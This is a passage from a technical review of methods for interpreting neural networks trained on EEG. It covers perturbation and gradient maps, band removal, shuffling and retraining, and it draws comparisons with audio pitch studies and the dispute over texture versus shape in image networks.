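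The Freiburg networks received voltages rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1. With the division, noise on 500 frequencies adds up to a random signal with a standard deviation of about 16, which would be far stronger than the recording. Without the division, the standard deviation is about 0.03. The published steps don't mention the scaling, but *Amplitude Perturbation Visualization* uses the numerical library NumPy, which skips the division by default. Accuracy also barely changed, which is easy to reconcile only with the smaller figure, so the noise in 2017 was probably about 3% as strong as the signal.

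Even so, the noise can be large relative to the signal at some frequencies. EEG amplitudes fall steeply as frequency rises, so the same amount of noise changes a weak high-gamma wave proportionally more than a strong alpha wave. At a frequency where the signal is 30 times weaker than average, the noise would be about as large as the signal.

A perturbation map can rank features differently depending on whether amplitudes change by a fixed amount or by a percentage. Suppose a score changes by −0.02 per microvolt at 10 Hz, where the amplitude is 7 microvolts, and by 0.08 per microvolt at 80 Hz, where the amplitude is 1 microvolt. If equal noise is added at both frequencies, the map's value is four times as large in magnitude at 80 Hz. But a 10% increase in amplitude changes the score by −0.014 at 10 Hz and by only 0.008 at 80 Hz.

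Hartmann and colleagues therefore multiplied each amplitude by a random factor, to give the noise a similar relative strength at every frequency. They drew the factors from a normal distribution written as N(1, 0.02). If 0.02 is the variance, a typical change is 14%; if it is the standard deviation, a typical change is 2%. For a network that responds in proportion to each change, the map's value becomes

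rⱼ = gⱼAⱼ / √(Σ (gₖAₖ)²),

so each slope now counts in proportion to the amplitude it acts on. Multiplicative noise suits the question of what a given percentage change would do. To learn which amplitudes move the score most from one real trial to the next, an experimenter would scale the noise to each amplitude's natural variation.

The choice probably has little effect on where the peaks in the 2017 frequency profile lie. Typical EEG amplitudes change gradually with frequency, so rescaling the noise is unlikely to create or remove a distinct peak in the high-gamma band, but it could easily change that peak's height relative to the one in the alpha band.

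Additive noise can also push a weak amplitude below zero. If the amplitude is 0.5 and the noise is −1.5, the result is −1, which is equivalent to an amplitude of 1 with the opposite phase. The calculation would record a large decrease, although the wave had doubled in size. The result is negative in about 16% of draws when the original amplitude equals the noise's standard deviation, but in only about 0.1% when it is three times as large.

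One solution is to set negative amplitudes to zero and correlate the score with the actual change in amplitude. This weakens the randomisation slightly, because the average change is then larger on trials with low amplitudes, and low amplitudes can be related to the class. Schirrmeister and colleagues include no rule for negative amplitudes in their steps, and the Braindecode tutorial doesn't mention one, so users should check what their version of the software does. Multiplicative noise of 2% or even 14% almost never produces a negative amplitude.

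### Curved responses

A perturbation map, like a correlation map, can miss a curved relation. Suppose a network's score is highest when alpha amplitude is 7 microvolts, and falls by n² when the amplitude differs from that by n microvolts. On a trial with an amplitude of 7, noise of +1 and noise of −1 both lower the score by 1, so the correlation between noise and score is zero, even if the network uses only alpha.

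The score for "feet" could have this shape at an electrode where alpha is strong at rest, weak during hand movements and in between during foot movements. On trials where the amplitude isn't 7, the slope is not zero, but it can still cancel across trials. For example, it is +4 when the amplitude is 5 and −4 when the amplitude is 9.

Correlating the score changes with the squared noise as well as the noise itself would reveal the curve, as would making separate maps for trials with low, medium and high alpha. A separate map for every trial would be too noisy to read, because 400 rounds on one trial give chance correlations of about 0.05, well above the values on a typical map.

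### When one feature covers for another

Suppose a network scores a right-hand movement by adding the evidence from alpha, a, to the evidence from beta, b, and capping the total at 1. On a trial where a and b are both 1, a small change to either leaves the total above 1, so the score stays the same and both features look unused. Completely removing one feature also leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough on its own.

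Unlike redundancy among units, this problem also affects perturbation maps, because changing alpha leaves the evidence from beta intact.

The table compares this network with two simpler ones on a trial where a = b = 1.

| Score | Correlation with small noise, each feature | Change after removing one feature | Change after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.71 | −1 | −2 |
| −(a − 1)² − (b − 1)² | 0 | −1 | −2 |
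| a + b, up to a maximum of 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An experimenter has to remove both features to see that the last network uses them. One who suspects that beta is masking the effect of perturbing alpha can remove beta first and then perturb alpha. Shapley values assign half the credit to each feature.

If a network multiplies two signals, the perturbation map can be blank. Correlating the score changes with the product of the two noise values would reveal the interaction. But 5,544 amplitudes form more than 15 million pairs, so in practice the experimenter has to choose a few pairs in advance, such as alpha and beta at the same electrode.

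### Thousands of changes at once

The more amplitudes change in each round, the harder it is for the effect of any one of them to stand out. The network that Hartmann and colleagues studied takes 522 samples from each of 128 electrodes. A Fourier transform of one such window gives 262 frequencies per electrode, or 33,536 amplitudes in total. If they all matter equally, each has a correlation of

r = 1/√33,536 ≈ 0.0055.

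With n pairs of noise and score change, chance correlations are about 1/√n. An r of 0.0055 is twice that when n is about 134,000, which takes 168 rounds of 800 training trials each. But the map has so many values that about 1,500 of them would exceed twice the chance level even if the network ignored amplitude. An 80% chance of detecting any given effect, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm anywhere on the map, requires about 1.07 million pairs, or about 1,300 rounds.

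Conditions were better in the original study, which had 44 electrodes and 352,000 pairs per participant. A four-second trial has 501 frequencies, so equal weights would give correlations of about 0.0067, four times the chance level. Averaging the correlations over the 25 frequencies between 7 and 13 Hz also divides the chance level by five, without weakening the effect, provided that the correlations all have the same sign.

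The order of averaging also matters. Hartmann and colleagues averaged absolute correlations over filters, electrodes, participants and several repetitions of the procedure. If each correlation came from a single round of about 800 trials, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.028, five times the value expected from equal weights. More repetitions would make this chance average more stable but wouldn't lower it. It should be about the same at every layer, so it can't explain the differences they found between layers, but it could hide weak effects. Computing each correlation over all the rounds together, before taking its absolute value, lowers the chance average.

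Perturbing fewer amplitudes at once also reduces dilution. An experimenter who cares only about alpha can leave the other frequencies unchanged, so their effects don't add to the variation in the score. The gradient version avoids dilution altogether because it calculates the slope for each amplitude without random noise.

### Signals that no brain produces

Neighbouring electrodes record overlapping sources, so perturbing one electrode at a time easily produces an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data.

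Suppose the alpha amplitudes a and b at two neighbouring electrodes each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The difference a − b then has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Raising a by 1 while keeping b fixed is an ordinary change for that electrode, but it moves a − b by more than three standard deviations, and real recordings almost never contain such a difference.

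Training does little to determine how a network responds there. Imagine one network that outputs b, and another that outputs

b + 10 · max(0, |a − b| − 1).

The extra term is zero unless the two amplitudes differ by more than 1, which happens on about one real trial in 600, so the two networks would make nearly identical predictions on a participant's 880 training trials. But if a = b and an experimenter raises a by 2, the first network's output stays the same and the second's rises by 10. The experiment describes the second network correctly, but it is misleading about how that network classifies almost all real trials.

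Small noise is less likely to cause this problem. Noise of 0.03 on each amplitude would hardly ever make two equal amplitudes differ by close to 1, so the map would be correct for the second network on nearly every trial.

Changing the amplitude of each frequency independently creates signals that are unnatural in time as well as across the scalp. A brief burst of alpha is a sum of many steady waves that reinforce one another during the burst and cancel out before and after it. If their amplitudes change by unrelated amounts, the waves no longer cancel exactly, and a faint rhythm appears where the recording had none. Isolating the alpha band with a filter and then enlarging the burst in the voltages avoids this.

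The noise would look more natural if it had the same covariance Σ between electrodes as the recordings. For a linear network with weights w, the change in score is then w·ε, and its covariance with the noise on electrode i is

cov(εᵢ, Δs) = (Σw)ᵢ.

This quantity also determines the correlation map of a linear network's output. With realistic noise, an electrode that the network ignores therefore gets a high value when the network uses its neighbour, which is the problem that independent noise solved.

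Regressing the score changes on all the noise values at once recovers w, since the experimenter knows every value, but this takes more data when the noise is correlated. If the noise at two electrodes correlates at 0.95, the estimate for each has about ten times the variance it would have with independent noise of the same size, so the experimenter needs about ten times as many rounds for the same precision. Alternatively, the experimenter can estimate the underlying sources with spatial filters, change the strength of one source, and calculate what every electrode would have recorded.

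### What does the 99.5% check rule out?

Schirrmeister and colleagues checked accuracy on the altered trials because even small changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. If a network had classified all 880 of a participant's training trials correctly, it could misclassify at most four of the altered trials and stay above 99.5% of its original accuracy.

If the noise had pushed the signals so far from the training data that the network could no longer recognise them, many trials would have changed class. That did not happen, so the maps describe a network that was still working.

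However, accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest score, so scores of 8, 1, 0 and 0 could become 4, 3, 1 and 0 without causing an error. The map depends on those score changes, whether or not they alter the decision. The check also used the trials on which the network had trained. Test trials would have made it stricter, because the correct class's score usually leads by a smaller margin on new trials.

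A network can also make the right decision about a very unnatural signal. If every voltage in a trial were 100 times too large, a linear classifier without a constant term would still choose the same class. High accuracy on altered trials is therefore weak evidence that they resemble real ones. An experimenter could test the resemblance directly by training a second classifier to tell altered trials from originals. If it did no better than guessing on new trials, the alterations would at least not be obvious.

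The check also does not show that the network uses amplitude, because a network that used only the phases would lose no accuracy. Weaker noise makes the check easier to pass, but passing it is then weaker evidence of what would happen if alpha disappeared.

### Removing a band instead of adding noise

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) study five large pretrained EEG models with a framework that combines several explanation methods. A band-stop filter removes one frequency band, such as alpha, entirely from one electrode's signal. The framework uses this filtered signal as the baseline for integrated gradients, the path calculation that Kechris and colleagues adapted to frequencies, and sums the result over time.

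Since the two signals differ at only one electrode, the result is simply

output for the original signal − output for the filtered signal.

Running the network on both signals would give the same number without any gradients. The gradient calculation would be worthwhile only if the researcher wanted to see how the contribution was spread over time, which the sum does not show.

Removal avoids several problems with noise. It changes one feature at a time, so the others can't dilute the effect. With 19 electrodes and five bands, as in one of Ma and Wang's datasets, this requires 95 altered copies of each recording. Removal can also detect curved responses that noise misses, as the table above shows. It puts frequencies on a common relative scale, because every band loses all of its power. In the example with slopes of −0.02 and 0.08 per microvolt, removing the waves changes the score by +0.14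 at 10 Hz and −0.08 at 80 Hz, the same order of importance as with multiplicative noise.

The drawback of removing the alpha band from one electrode is that the change is much larger and less natural. Real scalp recordings don't have normal alpha at one electrode and none at the next. If the network's score changes, the cause may be the missing alpha or the unnatural difference between neighbouring electrodes. Removing the band from all electrodes together avoids this mismatch but can't produce a scalp map.

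The result also depends on how the experimenter removes the band. Setting its Fourier amplitudes to zero removes exactly that band, but the sharp edges in the spectrum can cause ripples across the whole recording. A band-stop filter with gentle edges causes less rippling but leaves some of the band behind and weakens the frequencies just outside it.

A context-aware mask replaces the masked part of a signal with a value predicted from the rest. If a and b have a correlation of 0.95 and are both centred on zero, it replaces a with 0.95b. For a network that outputs (a + b)/2, this typically changes the output by 0.16, compared with 0.5 if the mask replaces a with zero. The context-aware mask keeps the input realistic, but it makes a look less important because most of a's value can be predicted from b. If the network ignores a, both methods correctly show no effect.

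Ma and Wang checked whether their rankings of electrodes and time segments matched the effects of masking each one, but they don't report a similar check for bands. The results for electrodes varied widely. When CBraMod identified people without depression, the ranking from integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the masking effects. For BIOT on normal recordings from another dataset, the same method gave a correlation of −0.350.

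One of the methods they checked, occlusion, also masks parts of the input, so its results should agree closely with the check. On those normal recordings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.991 for one model but −0.412 for BIOT, though the negative value isn't statistically significant. A real disagreement could arise if occlusion masked an electrode's time segments separately while the check masked the whole electrode, because the model can use the remaining segments when only one is masked. Different replacement values could also produce different rankings.

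Even good agreement is limited evidence, because the check also masks inputs. If a network reacts strongly to the gap a mask leaves, the explanation method and the check can share an error.

### Shuffling and retraining

Shuffling a feature between trials gives each trial a real value from another trial. This preserves the feature's distribution but breaks its relation to the other features. If features a and b have a correlation of 0.95, shuffling a raises the standard deviation of the difference between them from 0.32 to 1.41. About half of the shuffled trials then have a difference so large that fewer than 3 in 1,000 real trials would reach it.

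A conditional shuffle exchanges values of a only between trials with similar values of b. This keeps the combinations of a and b realistic but changes a much less, so the effect of a looks smaller, for the same reason as with a context-aware mask. The choice between the two shuffles matters most for correlated features, which in EEG include neighbouring electrodes and often neighbouring frequencies.

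Retraining is another way to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter removes a feature from all the training and test data, trains a new network and compares its accuracy with the original's. Because the new network learned from signals without the feature, a drop in accuracy can't be due to unfamiliar inputs.

If an experimenter retrains the network after removing a feature, the comparison no longer describes the original network. Suppose the correct answer is b, the original network outputs b, and another feature, a, correlates with b at 0.99. Replacing b with its mean removes all of the original network's ability to predict the answer. But a new network trained without b can use a and still account for 98% of the variation, which makes b look dispensable even though the original network relied on it completely.

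For the Freiburg recordings, retraining without alpha would show whether the remaining bands contain enough information to classify the movements. If accuracy fell clearly, we would have good reason to expect a well-trained network to use alpha. If accuracy stayed the same, the original network could still have relied on alpha heavily or not at all. The experimenter would need to train several networks with alpha and several without, because accuracy varies between training runs.

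### Gradient maps on simulated EEG

In real recordings, nobody knows for certain which features a network should find. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG using simulated ground truth*, therefore created artificial EEG in which they knew where the informative feature was. In separate tasks, the classes differed in the timing of a brain response, in frequency or in the distribution of activity over the scalp. They trained networks on each task at five levels of background noise. On the frequency task, accuracy fell from 98% with the least noise to 42% with the most, compared with 25% for guessing.

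They then compared twelve heatmap methods, all of which work backwards through the network from its output. They measured whether each heatmap highlighted the right feature and whether it changed when they randomised the network's weights or the training labels. A heatmap that shows what a network has learned should change substantially, because either kind of randomisation destroys the learned relation between signal and class.

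Plain gradients, the most common method in the reviewed EEG studies, located the features well, but their heatmaps stayed similar after either kind of randomisation in all three tasks. GradCAM++, which uses the outputs of a late layer, did worst overall. DeepLift, which compares the network's responses to the actual input and a reference input, did best. Multiplying the gradient by the input also worked well.

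The failure of plain gradients is surprising because they passed similar tests in an earlier study of image networks, which Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal cite. The only other method that passed in that study was GradCAM, a relative of GradCAM++. A method that passes on images may therefore still fail on EEG.

Many gradient heatmaps discard the sign, which could partly explain why they look alike for different classes. If raising a voltage increases one class's score by as much as it lowers another's, the two unsigned heatmaps have the same value at that point. The network's architecture may also determine much of the pattern, since every class's gradient passes back through the same arrangement of filters and pooling.

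These results are a reason for caution about the gradient version of the perturbation map, which starts from the same voltage gradients. The map then combines these gradients into a slope for each amplitude, keeps the signs and averages over trials, so it could do better or worse than the heatmaps in the test. A convincing gradient map should change markedly when the user randomises the weights or retrains the network on shuffled labels.

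Multiplying each slope by its amplitude might help, as multiplying by the input did for the heatmaps. For a network that responds in proportion to each change, the multiplication gives the same pattern as multiplicative noise. But the simulation multiplied gradients by voltages, not amplitudes, so it doesn't show that multiplying by amplitude would help.

The comparison did not include the noise version. The two versions agree for a nearly linear network, so any insensitivity to training would affect both. If the network's response is bumpy, the noise version could reflect training better. An experimenter could easily test this on the artificial recordings by perturbing the amplitudes, checking whether the map peaked at the planted frequency, and repeating the procedure with random weights and shuffled labels.

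## Do the methods work for features other than band power, and for other signals?

A correlation map requires a formula for the feature's value, and a perturbation map requires a way to change the feature in the input. Neither requirement is specific to band power or EEG. Researchers have made perturbation maps for phase and voltage, and others have run similar experiments on the pitch of voices and the textures in photographs. In each case, the researchers had to specify the feature first, and the way they changed it sometimes determined the result.

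### Phase

Hartmann and colleagues tested how sensitive their networks were to phase as well as amplitude. They had trained these networks for the 14 Freiburg participants, and the networks classified 88.6% of test trials correctly on average. They measured sensitivity to amplitude as the average change in a filter's output, but this measure doesn't work for phase.

If a 10 Hz wave shifts by half a cycle, the peaks in the output of a filter that follows the wave move by 50 milliseconds. Some outputs rise and others fall, so the mean change is close to zero even though almost every output changes. Hartmann and colleagues therefore correlated the filter's outputs for the original signal with its outputs for the shifted signal across time. The correlation is low or negative for a filter that follows the wave, and close to 1 for a filter that measures only the wave's strength. In an illustration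 in *Perturbation Visualization*, these correlations are −0.94 and 0.97.

For a filter without a nonlinear step, the correlation is approximately

r = Σ s(f) · cos(δ(f)),

where δ(f) is the shift at frequency f and s(f) is that frequency's share of the variance in the filter's output. If 10 Hz accounts for 80% of the variance and only that frequency shifts, by half a cycle, r is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

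Hartmann and colleagues drew a random shift δ for each frequency in each trial and correlated the shifts with r. The cosine is the same for a forward and a backward shift, so r should not correlate with δ unless the calculation ignores the shift's direction. The published steps don't mention ignoring the direction, but the strong results would be hard to explain otherwise. Anyone repeating the analysis could correlate r with cos(δ) instead.

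They shifted the phase of each frequency by the same amount at all electrodes. Separate shifts would also have changed the timing between electrodes, and a network could respond to that change instead of to the phase itself. As a result, the measure can't show whether the network uses timing differences between electrodes.

Sensitivity to phase was highest at the first filtering stage and fell with depth, while sensitivity to amplitude rose. Phase sensitivity vanished at the second stage for high gamma, the third for beta and the fourth for alpha, the same stages at which amplitude sensitivity levelled off. High gamma followed this pattern in all 14 participants, but in four of them sensitivity to alpha phase had already vanished at the third stage. The network therefore seems to measure amplitude much as a hand-designed program would, with early filters following the wave and later stages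 combining their outputs over several cycles until the phase no longer matters.

A late filter could still respond to the timing of changes in a rhythm. In the invented second of EEG, alpha drops halfway through because of how the waves at 9, 10 and 11 Hz line up. The test measures the effect of shifting each frequency while all the others shift at random, so a response to how the waves line up would mostly average out.

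### The signals that drive a filter most strongly

Hartmann and colleagues also looked for features without deciding in advance what to change. For each filter, they collected the stretches of EEG that produced the highest 10% of its outputs, taking at most one per trial. They fitted a sine wave and a straight line to each stretch and to the median of each filter's stretches.

The sine wave fitted better than the line at every stage, but this is weak evidence that the filters detect sine waves. The sine wave had four adjustable numbers to the line's two, and a small piece of a slow sine wave is almost a straight line. The frequencies of the fitted waves are more informative. At the first stage, they lay in the alpha, beta and high-gamma bands. High gamma disappeared at the second stage and beta at the third, and alpha became much rarer at the fourth. This agrees with the phase results, even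 though this analysis used unaltered signals.

At the first stage, the phases of the fitted alpha and beta waves clustered around two values half a cycle apart, whereas a Fourier transform compares the signal with two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Waves half a cycle apart are upside-down copies of each other, so one filter responds to the upward swing and another to the downward swing. The next step in the network compresses negative outputs, so adding the two filters' outputs after that step would give a rough measure of amplitude.

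At the fourth stage, the sine wave fitted hardly better than the line. The length of the receptive field may explain this, because a single sine wave describes almost any second and a half of EEG poorly. But some of the medians were nearly flat at first and then oscillated more and more strongly, and some of these looked more like the mu rhythm, an alpha-range rhythm of the motor cortex, than like a pure sine wave. Hartmann and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of more complex features. They judged the shapes by eye, from plots of one randomly chosen filter per participant at each stage.

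An experimenter could test the idea with a perturbation, adding a growing oscillation to some trials and the same oscillation reversed in time to others. The two have the same amplitude at every frequency, so a filter that measured only amplitude would respond equally to both.

### Voltages over time

When people notice a mistake, the voltage on the scalp rises and falls in a fairly fixed pattern over the next second, so the natural feature to test is the voltage at a particular moment. The experimenter makes a perturbation map the same way as before, but adds the noise to the voltages instead of the Fourier amplitudes.

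The choice between the amplitude map and the voltage map matters because each can be blank for a feature that shows up in the other. Suppose a network's score is the voltage at time t₀. Raising the amplitude at frequency f by one unit then changes the score by cos(2πft₀ + φ). If the phase φ varies randomly between trials, this change is positive as often as it is negative, so it cancels across trials and the amplitude map is blank. The voltage map has a single bright spot at t₀. If the score is the sum of the squared voltages, its slope with respect to the voltage x(t) is 2x(t), which is positive at the peaks of a wave and negative at the troughs. These slopes cancel across trials, so the voltage map is blank, but the amplitude map is not.

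Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017) found such a case in *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*. They recorded EEG from five people watching videos of a robot arm that either poured a drink into a glass or spilled it, and from 12 people watching robots that either lifted a ball or dropped it. They used the deep Freiburg design to classify the recordings as success or failure, and compared it with the band-power method from the 2017 study and a linear classifier that works directly on voltages.

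| Task and part of the video | Deep network | Linear classifier on voltages | Band-power method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring, 2.5–5 s | 78.2% | 67.5% | 60.1% |
| Grasping, 4–7 s | 64.6% | 58.5% | 53.1% |

Behncke and colleagues describe the band-power method as performing at chance on the grasping task, where chance is 50%. They made amplitude maps but did not publish them because they looked noisy.

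Their voltage maps were much clearer. For pouring, the strongest values were at the back of the head, over the visual areas, about 3.1 and 3.7 seconds into the video. For grasping, the effects were more widespread and began abruptly at about 4.75 seconds, around when viewers could first see whether the robot would succeed.

Behncke and colleagues checked whether these moments coincided with simple visual differences, such as the pixel-by-pixel difference between the success and failure videos, and found no obvious relation. This doesn't count against the maps, because an event that matters to the viewer, such as a ball starting to slip, can change few pixels. *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals* (2018) used the same approach to study how a network recognised which type of robot a person was watching. It also perturbed voltages because the band-power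 method had done poorly, and again found no obvious link between the informative moments and changes in the video.

The noisy amplitude map shows no consistent effect of amplitude. The network still learned something, since it classified the grasping videos better than chance. It may even have used part of the signal in the alpha band, because a slow voltage wave contains those frequencies too.

Even that conclusion depends on the amount of data. With 800 trials, the 30 rounds that Behncke and colleagues ran would give 24,000 pairs of noise and score change, and correlations of about 0.0065 would arise by chance. Three seconds of signal from 128 electrodes contain about 48,000 amplitudes. If they all mattered equally, each would have a correlation of only 0.0046, so single values would look noisy even for a network that relied entirely on amplitude. Averaging over a frequency band and over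 12 people would reveal an effect that had the same sign in everyone, but not one that varied between people. The best check is to run the same number of rounds on a network known to respond to band power, such as one trained on the movement data. If its map is clear, a weak map for the grasping task is much less likely to be the result of too little data.

### Two maps of the same networks

*Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG* (Völker, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2017) includes both kinds of map. In one of its two tasks, 31 people had to quickly press the button that matched the middle letter of five, and they pressed the wrong one about 22% of the time. In the other, four people controlled a robot through an on-screen menu using imagined movements and other mental tasks, and an error was a wrong step in the menu.

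The voltage maps for both tasks had a peak near the top of the head between 300 and 500 milliseconds after an error, where a more positive voltage raised the score for "error". Earlier research had found a brain response to errors at the same place and time. The map for the menu task also had an earlier peak at the back of the head, perhaps because people could only see those errors on the screen.

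The amplitude maps differed more. In the letter task, extra amplitude at the lowest frequencies raised the error score at electrodes towards the front of the head. In the menu task, the strongest effect at those frequencies was over the right motor cortex, where extra amplitude lowered the score.

Networks trained on one task failed on the other, even though the two tasks shared a voltage peak. Their accuracies were 48% and 42%, where guessing would give 50%. Völker and colleagues suggest that the differences in the amplitude maps may explain the failure, but they didn't test this. Four people are also too few to establish what is typical of the menu task.

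### Pitch and frequency bands in audio

Audio networks also receive waveforms or spectra, so similar experiments are easy to run on them. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell male from female speakers using recordings of spoken digits. The network received spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. It was 95.9% accurate on speakers who were not in its training data.

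Tracing the output back through the network suggested that the network relied on the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as the pitch of the voice, and on the next few multiples of that frequency. Becker and colleagues tested this by scaling the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by 1.5 and that of the women's by 0.66. Accuracy fell to 20.3%.

That is well below the roughly 50% expected if the network had been guessing on the stretched spectrograms. It classified about 80% of the speakers as the opposite sex, as it should if it used the altered features in the expected way. The remaining 20% does not necessarily contradict this explanation. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) gives typical fundamental frequencies of 85–155 Hz for men and 165–255 Hz for women, so a man with a fundamental of 85 Hz would end up at about 128 Hz, still within the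 male range.

However, stretching the frequency axis moves everything in the spectrogram, including the resonances of the throat and mouth, which also differ between men and women. The experiment shows that the network uses something that scales with frequency, but not that it uses pitch alone. An experimenter could separate the effect of pitch from that of the resonances by changing the fundamental frequency while keeping the resonances in place.

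The form of the input also affects which features a network learns. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* compares two networks of similar design on the same voices. The network that received waveforms relied on the fundamental frequency and its first one or two multiples, and was 92% accurate. The network that received frequency amplitudes was 98% accurate. It relied mostly on the fundamental, and for women also on low frequencies that contained only noise.

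In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) removed one frequency band at a time from recordings that mixed speech with background sounds, either of which could be artificial. They tested four detectors built on large pretrained networks and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of missed fakes and false alarms are equal.

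When only the background was fake, removing the band from 7.2 to 8 kHz hurt every detector's performance the most. When only the speech was fake, the most important band depended on the detector. For one built on the speech network XLS-R, it was the band below 0.8 kHz, and removing it raised the error rate from 21.2% to 32.5%. For another, built on the speech-recognition network Whisper, it was still the band from 7.2 to 8 kHz.

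For two detectors that included a language model, removing the top band slightly improved the detection of fake speech. In one of them, the error rate on fake speech fell from 23.7% to 21.4%, but the error rate on fake backgrounds rose from 13.4% to 19.5%. Ge and colleagues suggest that the top band mainly carries evidence about the background, which is misleading when the background is real and the speech is fake. An improvement after removing a feature can therefore be evidence that a network uses it, which a study that counted only losses of accuracy would miss.

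### Texture and shape in images

The longest dispute over such manipulations concerns photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but this result was hard to interpret because such images look very unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

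People named the shape in 95.9% of the cases where they named either the shape or the texture correctly. The answer from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, matched the shape in 22.1% of such cases and the texture in the rest. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same design on images whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, its answer matched the shape in 81% of cases.

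Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that tests with conflicting cues measure the wrong thing. A network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree and still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives each class 0.6 points if the texture matches and 0.4 if the shape matches. When the cues conflict, it always chooses the class that matches the texture, so the test shows a complete preference for texture. But either cue alone is enough for it to classify an ordinary photograph. If an experimenter removes the texture, the correct class still wins by 0.4 to 0, and if the experimenter removes the shape, it wins by 0.6 to 0. A perturbation map would give texture 0.83 and shape 0.55, which correctly shows that both affect the score.

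Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of feature at a time. They removed texture by smoothing the images with a filter that preserves strong edges, and shape by cutting the images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 83% with a shuffled three-by-three grid. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Humans kept 76% of their accuracy in the same test, and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure kept 62%.

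Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the newer procedure may have helped partly because it alters training images in ways that resemble shuffling. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which are absent from the ordinary photographs used to train a network. The results varied with the subject of the images, even with the same network design. Suppressing colour did the most distinctive damage on medical images, while suppressing texture did so on aerial and satellite images.

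Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing. They estimated how much each manipulation blurred the differences between 16 categories of object, using features that didn't come from the networks. Their index is

1 − J(altered) / J(original),

where J is the variation between categories divided by the variation within them. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when they suppressed texture than when they suppressed shape. That reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

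The result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations, rather than because of the matching. They blurred the images instead of using the edge-preserving filter, and warped them instead of shuffling pieces. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each manipulation, four of the five networks did worse on blurred images than on warped ones.

| How the experimenters changed the images | Result for ResNet-50 | Apparent reliance |
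|---|---|---|
| Combined the shape of one object with the texture of another | Followed texture in 77.9% of correct decisions | Texture |
| Edge-preserving smoothing, or shuffling a six-by-six grid | Kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, 28% after shuffling | Local shape |
| Blurring, or warping | Kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring, 72% after warping | Texture |

Blurring also weakens the fine edges that define local shape, so part of the loss in the last row may not be due to texture. The index's features also depend on where in the image each detail lies, so warping an image could raise the index without making the object harder to recognise. A warped image would then seem as damaged as a blurred one when it was actually less damaged, which would make networks appear to rely on texture.

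The images with conflicting cues also have problems. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) made the texture in the background less prominent, and every network it tested then followed shape more often. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the usual score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%, so the score ignores most of their answers.

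No single experiment here settles whether convolutional networks rely on texture, because "texture" covers many image properties and each manipulation changes a different mixture of them. Similarly, there are many ways to raise alpha power.

### Features that nobody has named

For hand movements, decades of research had pointed to band power before anyone trained a network. There is less guidance for other tasks. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (2020) notes that nobody knows in advance which type of feature best separates normal from abnormal recordings, so it tested features based on time, amplitude, phase and the connections between electrodes. Even a long list of features can be incomplete. In the audit of pretrained EEG models, known features recovered on average about four-fifths of the models' advantage over noise.

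An alternative is to look at the recordings that produce the strongest response, as Hartmann and colleagues did for single filters. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) did this for a network that distinguishes men from women by their EEG. Some of the recordings with the highest scores didn't look like plausible brain activity, and it wasn't easy to tell from their voltages or spectra what the network had responded to. The method can therefore show that a list of features is incomplete, but it may not identify the missing feature.

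In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) automated the search for the frequencies that determine an audio network's answer. Their program divides a recording into groups of frequencies, which need not be adjacent, and tests which combinations of groups are enough to preserve the network's answer. It splits the important groups further and ranks the frequencies by importance. It then adds frequencies back, highest-ranked first, until the network gives its original answer, and continues until removing the chosen set from the full recording would change that answer.

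The program found that, for some types of music, two of the five networks relied on a small range near 8,000 Hz, where people don't usually expect to find musical information. Changing just one of the about 240,000 frequencies in a 30-second clip also altered the network's answer in 58% of cases.

The user of such a program doesn't have to name a frequency band, but has still chosen to describe the signal as a set of frequencies. If a network detects an oscillation that grows over time, the program can return the frequencies that make up the oscillation, but someone would still have to notice that the way they combine is what matters.

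## Can either map be read as a map of brain activity?

Schirrmeister and colleagues suggested that their sharply focused gamma maps might locate brain activity more precisely than ordinary maps of power against class. They also cautioned that a perturbation map describes the network, not the recordings. They gave the example of the alpha map for the right hand, where the positive values on the right side of the head may only mean that the network is removing noise that both sides share.

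### Changing the input and changing the brain

Earlier we modelled this case with alpha amplitudes of d − s on the left and d − 0.5s on the right, where s is evidence of right-hand movement and d is the shared fluctuation. The network subtracts the left amplitude from the right and doubles the result, which recovers s. What happens to the score when alpha changes depends on why it changes:

| What changes | Left alpha | Right alpha | "Right hand" score |
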